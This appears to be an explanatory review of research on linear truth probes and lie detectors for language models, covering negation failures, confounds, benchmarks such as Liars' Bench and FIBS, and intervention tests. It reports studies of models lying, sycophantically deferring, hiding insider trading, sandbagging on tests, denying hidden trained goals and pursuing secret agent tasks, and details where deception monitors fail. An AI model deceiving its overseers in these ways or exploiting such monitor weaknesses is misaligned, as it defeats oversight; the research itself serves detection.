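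Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two kinds of truth probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained the first kind on labeled statements about topics such as animals and cities. These probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic that wasn't in their training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were only 37% to 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

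The second kind used contrast-consistent search and was 50% to 57% accurate. A probe can minimize the formula above without any information about truth, by giving every plain statement a probability of 1 and every negated one a probability of 0. The probes at the model's last layer came close to this, with average probabilities of 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activations. That would stop a linear probe, because both groups would then have the same average score, but these probes were small neural networks. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes a related problem for linear probes: once the difference in wording is gone, the next most prominent difference between the statements may not be the model's knowledge.

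Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that truth directions become more general in larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in the 70B model the two directions were the same. In both models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

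### Two directions instead of one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failures on negation with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but reverses true and false for negated statements. Suppose a layer has one activation for each direction, with sizes G and P. If the training data contains only statements without "not", the difference of means points along (G, P).

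| Statement | True? | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (G, P) | G² + P² |
| Paris is in Italy | no | (−G, −P) | −G² − P² |
| Paris is not in Italy | yes | (G, −P) | G² − P² |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−G, P) | P² − G² |

The probe always classifies plain statements correctly. It classifies negated ones correctly if G is larger than P, and gets them all wrong if P is larger. If the training data has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, true statements average (G, 0) and false ones average (−G, 0), so the second activation cancels out, as the road did in the crossed design.

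Levinstein and Herrmann had added negated statements to the training data, and accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. But they added just 550 negated statements to about 16,000 plain ones, which would cancel only about 7% of P in a difference of means.

The second activation is positive for the two statements that pair Paris with France, so it could represent how closely a city and a country are associated, as Marks and Tegmark had suggested.

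The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer within a model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both.

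This matches the calculation, because G² and P² correspond to how much of the variation between true and false statements each direction explains. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 38% of this variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Depending on which layer of this model a researcher probed, they could have found complete failure, no clear transfer or good transfer. Results also differ between models, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that failure on negation depends more on the model than on the probe.

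A model can answer poorly about negated statements even when a probe can tell from its activations whether they are true. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested, but several models trained only to predict text did not use this information in their answers. Training such models further to be assistants fixed the problem.

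### Other things a truth probe might detect

A probe that handles negation could still be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several possibilities, such as "commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Contrast-consistent search doesn't rule these out. If most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation, so a probe for common belief would fit its formula as well as a probe for truth would.

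The table compares truth with three alternatives.

| Statement | True? | Likely text? | Commonly believed? | What the prompt asks for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", after a request for a fact | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Paris is in Italy", after a request for a fact | no | no | no | no |
| "Paris is not in Italy", after a request for a fact | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Humans have only five senses", after a request for a fact | no | yes | yes | no |
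| "Paris is in Italy", after a request for a lie | no | perhaps | no | yes |

A training set of cases like the first two can't distinguish these possibilities. Marks and Tegmark tested the second, that probes track how likely the text is, by training probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a very likely or a much less likely word. These probes did well on Spanish vocabulary, where the true statements were also the likely ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were unlikely. Likelihood therefore can't explain the success of truth probes that work on both kinds of data.

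Undisputed statements make it harder to rule out that a probe tracks common belief instead of truth. The prompt is easier to vary. When Poulis and colleagues told the model to judge whether each statement was correct, the probes' directions changed, and some probes transferred better to other factual tasks.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more broadly. They used five kinds of truth:

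- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong

Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 true and false statements for each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed unclear ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

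They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics to find its usual answers. Then they repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user stated the model's usual answer and the model gave it again. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't use agreement to tell lies from honest answers.

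In the second set, called expectation-inverted, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers counted true statements in this set as lies because the user expected false ones.

They trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 33.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | above 0.95 |
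| One kind of truth | The other kinds of truth | generally high, such as 0.99 from definitional to empirical |
| One kind of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| Everything | Each set | about as high as the best separate probe |

The five kinds of truth have little subject matter in common, so transfer among them is good evidence that a probe detects more than particular topics. But in four of the five sets, the prompt was "Please tell me a fact", so the true statements were also what the user had asked for.

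The labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, so a probe that ranked these statements only by truth would have an AUROC of 0, while one that ranked them only by what the prompt asked for would have an AUROC of 1. The actual AUROC was about 0.55, which fits neither.

In the other direction, the labels would lead us to expect some inversion. A probe trained on this set has learned to classify true statements as lies, and its AUROC of 0.28 means it often did the same with ordinary facts. Whether this is a failure depends on the concept. Under the standard definition of lying, a true statement that the speaker believes is not a lie, whatever the listener expects.

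The labels for sycophantic lying are also open to question. A model that switches to a Stanford professor's answer may now believe it, in which case it isn't lying. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, more often when it was less confident, as we would expect if it were deferring honestly. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions where the model had originally given its answer a probability above 0.5. This makes honest deference less likely but doesn't rule it out, since someone who is 60% sure can still reasonably defer to an expert.

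### What failed transfer and joint training show

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe can transfer poorly even when the model has a general truth direction, because the probe may have found a different direction that works equally well on its training data. For example, at a layer where P is larger than G, a probe trained on plain statements gets every negated statement wrong, even though the general direction is there and a probe trained on both kinds of statement would find it.

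Success after joint training doesn't show that the model has one concept of truth either. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for true factual statements, −1 for false ones, and 0 in conversations about the user's opinion. The second is 1 if the model keeps its own answer in such a conversation, −1 if it abandons it, and 0 for factual statements.

A probe trained on facts has the direction (1, 0) and gives every conversation a score of 0, so its AUROC on conversations is 0.5. A probe trained on both facts and conversations has the direction (1, 1) and classifies everything correctly. But neither activation represents truth in general, and the joint probe only adds the outputs of two separate detectors.

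Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions could be combinations of this kind. They extracted several by training a probe on all the sets, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what remained. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate on every set. After removing the general directions, they trained a separate probe on each set. Each probe was accurate on its own set but close to chance on the others, so the model also holds information specific to one kind of truth. The researchers conclude that truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific.

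A researcher can distinguish a shared feature from a sum of separate ones by leaving one kind of truth out of joint training and testing the probe on it. A sum of separate detectors would have no detector for the new kind. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* provides some evidence of this sort, because probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to other tasks. But Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

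How much the kinds of truth share also depends on the model's training. In the base version of Llama-70B, before training to act as an assistant, probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat version, this fell to 0.62. Llama-8B showed a similar drop, from 0.74 to 0.59. In two Qwen models, the corresponding change in the probes appeared only with stronger regularization.

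### Comparing directions where the data vary

Two truth probes can detect the same thing even if their directions have a low cosine. The cosine counts every dimension equally, but activations hardly vary in most of them, so even large differences between the probes in those dimensions barely change their scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions accounted for most of the variation.

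Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by giving more weight to dimensions that vary more:

similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. For example, the directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 1/10, or 0.1. Suppose the first activation has a variance of 100, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three vary independently. Then uᵀΣv is 100, and both uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are 109, so the Mahalanobis similarity is 100/109, or 0.92. The Mahalanobis similarity is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

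Ying and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the test domain. The Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs, including some where the probe transferred almost perfectly. Nearly perpendicular truth directions are therefore weak evidence that a model has separate kinds of truth.

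Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for positive and negative test cases, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If, in addition, the probe trained on the test domain separates its groups very well, the similarity is approximately

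s / √(4 + s²)

| s | Mahalanobis similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The relationship also held in other models and layers, and for probes of gender and general text classification, with an R² above 0.93 each time. Ordinary cosine similarity had an R² of 0.44 for truth in Llama-70B and as low as 0.06 elsewhere. For difference-of-means probes, however, Mahalanobis similarity had an R² of only 0.79.

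The measure needs labeled data from the new domain, and a researcher with those labels could calculate the AUROC directly. It is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. It also can't show whether two probes agree because both detect truth or because both detect the same confound.

### When "true" and "what the model should say" have the same labels

Researchers often train truth probes on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is also the answer the model should give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a simple game to show how this overlap can mislead researchers. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewarded the language model Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely on every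 test with a rival.

The table shows the scores of two imaginary probes. The first detects the secret value, and the second detects the answer that training rewards.

| User | Secret value | Rewarded answer | Score, truth probe | Score, answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

A researcher who trains and tests only on allies can't tell these probes apart, because both have an AUROC of 1. On rivals, the truth probe still has an AUROC of 1 for the secret value, but the answer probe has an AUROC of 0. A researcher who had mistaken the answer probe for a truth probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

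In the experiment, probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the model's final layer. Probes trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so those activations still contained information about the secret value. The model answered with a letter whose meaning changed from one trial to the next, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter. The problem has the same structure as negation, with rivals in place of "not". The result again depended on the layer, and at some earlier layers, probes trained only on allies also ranked the rival cases correctly.

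The probes trained on both kinds of user had about twice as many examples, so the different labels may not explain the whole improvement. They may also have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of user was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it wasn't just reading a copied word. But that model was following an instruction to deceive, and Jayabahu's attempts to train a model to lie reliably in this version failed.

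Retraining the probe for each new prompt can be similarly misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. When each version had its own probe, trained on allies, the AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with another version and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986 on the same rival cases, although both were perfect on allies.

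Using one fixed probe helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in the probe, but it doesn't show what the probe detects. To find that out, researchers need labeled cases in which the true answer and the expected answer differ. They may not have such cases for a model whose lies they have not yet caught.

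## Testing lie and deception probes on new kinds of lie

Trustworthy examples of strategic lies are scarce, so researchers usually train probes on instructed lies, which they can get by prompting a model to lie. These probes often fail on other kinds of lie, and some of the failures show what the probes were detecting instead.

### The same statement under two instructions

In the usual training set, each pair of conversations has the same reply but opposite instructions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". One prompt describes the model as an honest assistant and the other as a deceptive one. The researcher writes the reply into both conversations and cuts off its last five words, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe learns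 to distinguish the two kinds of conversation using the model's activations on the reply.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used this design in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They meant the difference between the two conversations to represent the model's intention to complete the fact deceptively. But it could also represent the instruction itself, or the mention of deception in one conversation. We can't tell from the pairs which of these it represents, because all three occur together in every dishonest example.

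The researchers tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in richer scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The probes' AUROC was above 0.96, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researchers also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

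Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a reply by the average score of its tokens. Pooling tokens gives long replies more weight, so a few short ordinary replies with high scores hardly affect the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies. The error doesn't affect the AUROC.

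Ordinary requests are also an easy comparison because they have nothing to do with deception. A probe that detected deception only as a topic would separate them from a concealed trade just as well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that probes can respond to scenarios that involve deception. The false alarms that Gupta and colleagues found on sarcasm and recited excuses fit this explanation.

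### Putting true and false answers under one instruction

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested how much such probes depend on the prompt. The researchers collected false answers from models playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. When each answer followed the prompt that produced it, a copy of the instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.862 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When they put both the true and false answers after the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

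Whether this is a failure depends on what the probe is meant to detect, since a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is telling the truth but breaking character. The researchers therefore built further tests to find out what the probe was detecting. In one, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on these cases, so it usually scored the wrong answers as more truthful than the right ones. All but one of the earlier probes in the comparison also scored below chance. The probes that scored below chance seem to have learned to associate honesty with following instructions.

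The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts plus cases in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer, so that truth was no longer linked to obedience or to likely text. The new probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test, which is unsurprising after that training. It also scored 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. Its training data contained no such characters, so this second score is better evidence that removing the confounds helped.

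Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe from Cooney and colleagues scored almost perfectly on the three tests for known confounds but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers shared a character's prompt.

### Lies from seven settings

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four open models under test. The table gives results that Al Zami and colleagues report for the benchmark's own instruction-pair probe in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

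| Dataset | The lie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | The model states a falsehood about the world because the prompt encourages it | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | The model hides that it traded on inside information | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | A specially trained model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.45 |
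| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

The seventh dataset comes from models trained to answer falsely when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Instruction-pair probes performed near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

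The probe did well on the three datasets whose scenarios encourage the model to lie, and badly where the model lied for other reasons. We would expect this from a probe that detects encouragement to deceive. Doubtful labels may also contribute to the difference. Cooney and colleagues found mislabeled cases in the harm-pressure setting, where a model may give a wrong answer without meaning to deceive.

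A probe can score low even when the activations contain the necessary information. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested five kinds of probe at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, training them on lies from another collection. On denials of knowledge, every AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.19, but a probe trained on half of the denials scored 0.94 or 0.95 on the other half. They concluded that the model represents a false denial of knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication, but the wording of the replies could explain the results more simply.

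### When "I do not know" gives away the label

In the knowledge-report dataset, each prompt shows the model a hazardous question with four possible answers and asks only whether it knows the right one. Llama lied in 139 of the 2,139 examples, and 125 of these lies were denials of knowledge. The model usually admitted what it knew, so only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies were denials.

A detector could therefore do well just by scoring every denial 1 and every other reply 0. It would rank a lie above an honest reply in 83.9% of pairs and tie in 15.5%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.916, the figure Al Zami and colleagues report. Reversing the scores, so that denials count as honest, would give 1 − 0.916 = 0.084, close to the benchmark probe's 0.12. So the probe may only be giving low scores to replies such as "I do not know", and need not represent this kind of lie in reverse.

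High scores on this dataset are no more informative. An instruction-pair probe scored 0.936 at the model's middle layer, but when Al Zami and colleagues tested 1,000 random directions, the middle 95% of scores ranged up to 0.926. Denials and admissions apparently differ so much in the activations that even a random direction may separate them.

Al Zami and colleagues hoped to detect lies with directions obtained from role-play. The model answers 30 questions as each of several deceptive and honest characters, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The researchers started with an earlier set of 8 deceptive and 7 honest characters, then added 4 that deny knowledge they have, 3 that sincerely don't know and 3 that say what they know. The combined direction averaged 0.899 over Llama's five main datasets, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-pair probe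 at the same layer. It scored 0.912 on denials of knowledge.

Further tests showed that the last result came from wording. A direction built only from the ten new characters flagged 88% of the lies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these, the three main role-play directions scored 0.712 to 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions can score well above 0.5 here because the lies and honest denials follow different questions, and a direction may pick up some of that difference.

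### A direction for what the model knows

When two denials have the same wording, only the model's knowledge determines whether each is a lie. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies the model had told. They took 60 general questions the model could answer and 60 questions nobody could answer, about private or unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question, once in each of two wordings, which gave 240 sets of activations. The direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones, so the shared reply cancels out.

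They then tested this direction in four models on lies and honest denials with matched wording. A direction beats the random ones only if its value is higher than the one in the last column.

| Model | Best role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
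| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat the random range clearly in Llama and Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen. The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies, and only the opening sentence of each reply was the same. One role-play direction also beat the range in Mistral, so wording doesn't explain all of what these directions detect.

The knowledge direction did worse in other tests. When models trained to keep the user's gender secret denied knowing it, the direction scored 0.861 in Llama and 0.440 in Mistral. The Llama score was just above a random range that reached 0.824. In Gemma, the direction scored 0.277 on instructed lies, so it mostly ranked honest replies above lies. An ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer did about as well on Llama's identical denials, scoring 0.779.

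Even the good results could mean that the direction detects the kind of question rather than whether the model knows the answer. General questions and questions about unrecorded details differ in subject and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. With more closely matched questions, the classifier was still right 86% of the time, and the direction learned from them was almost the same as the old one. The test also differs from the training data because the hazardous questions all have answers, even when the model doesn't know them. A stricter comparison would use two models that give the same denial to the same question when only one of them knows the answer.

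### Many concepts or many wordings

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* proposes that probes transfer poorly because deception is not a single thing. The researchers trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions explained 71.0%.

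They also wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for its average performance | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 kinds, chosen separately for each dataset | 0.797 |

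The largest gain was on questions from the honesty benchmark MASK that the model knew the answer to. The original probe scored 0.374 on these, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

Choosing the best of 16 probes after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but the choice was not arbitrary. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the same probe was best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice.

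They concluded that the probes detect intentions to deceive and that different kinds of deception need different probes. The 70.6% figure alone doesn't support this. Both sides of each pair use the same fact, so they differ only in their instructions. The instructions would therefore determine the probe's direction whether it learned an intention or only the words describing it. The wording of the prompts also largely determined the direction of Noël's evaluation-awareness probes.

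It is also unclear whether the matched probes did better because of the kind of deception or the wording of the instructions. Each kind had only one pair of instructions, so the kind and the wording always changed together. Using several pairs for each kind would separate their effects. If the kind matters, two "white lie" probes with differently worded instructions should succeed on the same datasets.

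The best available evidence for different kinds of lie comes from artificial test sets, one for each of the 16 kinds, with prompts worded differently from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, where random rankings would give about 3, and it beat the original probe for 12. But instructions produced these lies too, so a probe might respond to an instruction about forgery, for example, without detecting an intention to deceive.

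The probes also overlapped heavily. Scores from six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. This suggests fewer than 16 distinct directions, but the correlation can't show whether the shared part is deception or something that accompanies it. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction by contrasting flatterers and yes-men with critics and skeptics, using no deceptive characters. When they left out denials of knowledge, this direction transferred across kinds of lie better than their deception directions, with an average AUROC of 0.936 compared with 0.917 for the best deception direction. Success on many kinds of lie therefore doesn't show that a direction represents lying.

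### Lies without an instruction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies with lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on its own. In the spontaneous cases, the model had a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and another model judged whether each reply was deceptive. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on deceptive replies and its accuracy on honest replies.

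| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also works on more obvious cases. Another explanation is that the spontaneous data have one fewer confound. Both the honest and the deceptive replies followed prompts with an incentive to deceive, so a probe could not rely on the presence of an instruction. A probe that used only the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.604 on these data, which confirms that the prompts revealed little about the label.

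The 89.3% is the best result from several choices of tokens, and probes trained to classify the type of deception did much worse. When trained on instructed cases and tested on the spontaneous data, these probes correctly identified 99.5% of honest replies but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

The directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine of 0.52, and those for instructed and spontaneous omission had a cosine of 0.44. Unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.01, so the two settings share something. Because the prompt always stated the relevant fact, the shared part could represent a mismatch between that fact and the reply rather than an intention to deceive.

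Cooney and colleagues found worse transfer to the models they had trained to hide something. The median balanced accuracy of an instruction-pair probe fell from 85% on prompted lies to 52% on these models. It was also near chance when the researchers only prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret, so the probe seems to have trouble with this kind of lie even when the model hasn't been trained to tell it.

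### Training on 28 families of falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with broader training data. They trained their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, whatever the model's intention. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, including ordinary chats, deception games and false reports about tool results. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict either a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation.

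About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a question about the previous reply, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first reply and the answer to this question can each be honest or false, which gives four combinations. A "yes" is true after an honest reply and false after a lie, so the probe can't learn the label from that word alone. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

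To test a new conversation, they usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score it twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". The false answer should score higher, which is "yes" after a lie and "no" after an honest reply. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything that raises both, such as a suspicious topic.

Some of their probes are much more complex than a single direction. The largest is a small neural network with about 7 to 8 million parameters that takes input from many tokens and six layers. The simplest averages the scores of separate linear probes at up to six layers, and it also did well on several tests.

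One test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. A judge model from another country rated the answers, and the researchers kept only those rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, even though these lies differ greatly from most of the probes' training data.

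But this test doesn't control the wording. False answers may repeat official phrases that truthful answers avoid. Dropping the unclear answers also makes the task easier. The judge decided only whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed it. If a model had learned the official account as fact, its answer would be an honest mistake.

### Which rival explanations the controls exclude

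Other tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues provide stronger controls. In some, a prompt told an AI agent to carry out a secret task alongside its normal one. In others, models trained to pursue a hidden goal denied having it.

| What a probe might detect instead | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The word "yes" or "no" | Each can be true or false in the training data |
| The length of a conversation | The researchers controlled for it in the training data |
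| An instruction to pursue a secret task | Steps before the agent began the secret task counted as negatives, although the instruction was already present, and the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.987 |
| The wording of a denial | Two models denied the same goal in matching transcripts, and a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995 |
| A contradiction with earlier text | Nothing earlier in those conversations contradicted the denials |

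The matching denials come close to the strict comparison that the knowledge direction lacked. A probe can't get the label from the text, so the difference must come from the models. But the two models were trained differently, and a probe might detect that one model's training included talking about this goal.

A model trained to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs helps with this problem. It recommended the company when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but behaved like the original model for free users. It denied having the goal to both kinds of user. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, a probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. Training on the goal is therefore not enough to trigger the probe. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role for free users, doesn't believe it has the goal. Alternatively,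 the probe could be detecting that the trained behaviour is active, since training had kept the model close to its original behaviour with free users.

The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of eight models with hidden goals, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two that kept the user's gender secret. The one clear failure was the eighth model, which was trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English and had an AUROC of 0.63. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on such models.

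Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working correctly in this case, because the model may not have believed it had the goal when it denied having it. When they put an example of the model's underperformance earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example also made the denial contradict earlier text, which is the kind of falsehood the probe had learned to detect, so the AUROC would probably have risen even if the model had believed all along that it had the goal and the probe had missed it.

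How they selected cases also counts against their explanation. They kept only false denials that a monitor had flagged as lies after reading the model's written reasoning, so the reasoning presumably showed some awareness of the goal. They then removed the reasoning before running the probe. The model may have reconstructed the belief only while reasoning, or it may have learned to write about a goal it didn't otherwise represent.

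A simpler method did about as well as the largest probe on the hidden-goal models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probe may therefore use much the same information that a model uses to answer questions about its own honesty. On the agent tests, the best probes caught more of the secret-task steps than this method did at the same false-alarm rate, so they must have used additional information.

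## Changing the direction to see whether the model uses it

Even a probe that detected every kind of lie might rely on information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. To test this, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes. The table shows three ways to do this, where z is the list of activations and v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1.

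| Intervention | New activations | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Small step | z + εv, with ε close to 0 | The output is sensitive to the direction |
| Steering | z + αv, with α large enough to matter | A push along the direction is enough to change behaviour |
| Erasing | z − (v·z)v | The behaviour depends on what lies along the direction |

A correlation between scores and labels can't establish any of these. But each intervention changes whatever the direction contains, including any confound.

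### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues introduced the small-step test for image classifiers. Suppose a network gives each image a score h for the class "zebra", and a researcher has a direction v for "striped". The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes in image x is

S(x) = ∇h(z)·v

The gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation rises. The TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the share of zebra images for which this sensitivity is positive:

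TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the model's zebra score in 90% of zebra images. TCAV counts only the sign of S(x), so a tiny effect contributes as much as a large one. The researchers refit each direction against many sets of random images and keep it only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer.

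They also tested TCAV on networks where they could check its results. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across the bottom, and varied how often the captions matched the pictures. Testing the networks on pictures without captions then showed what each had relied on. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, whether a network relied on the picture or the caption depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores for picture and caption followed the same pattern.

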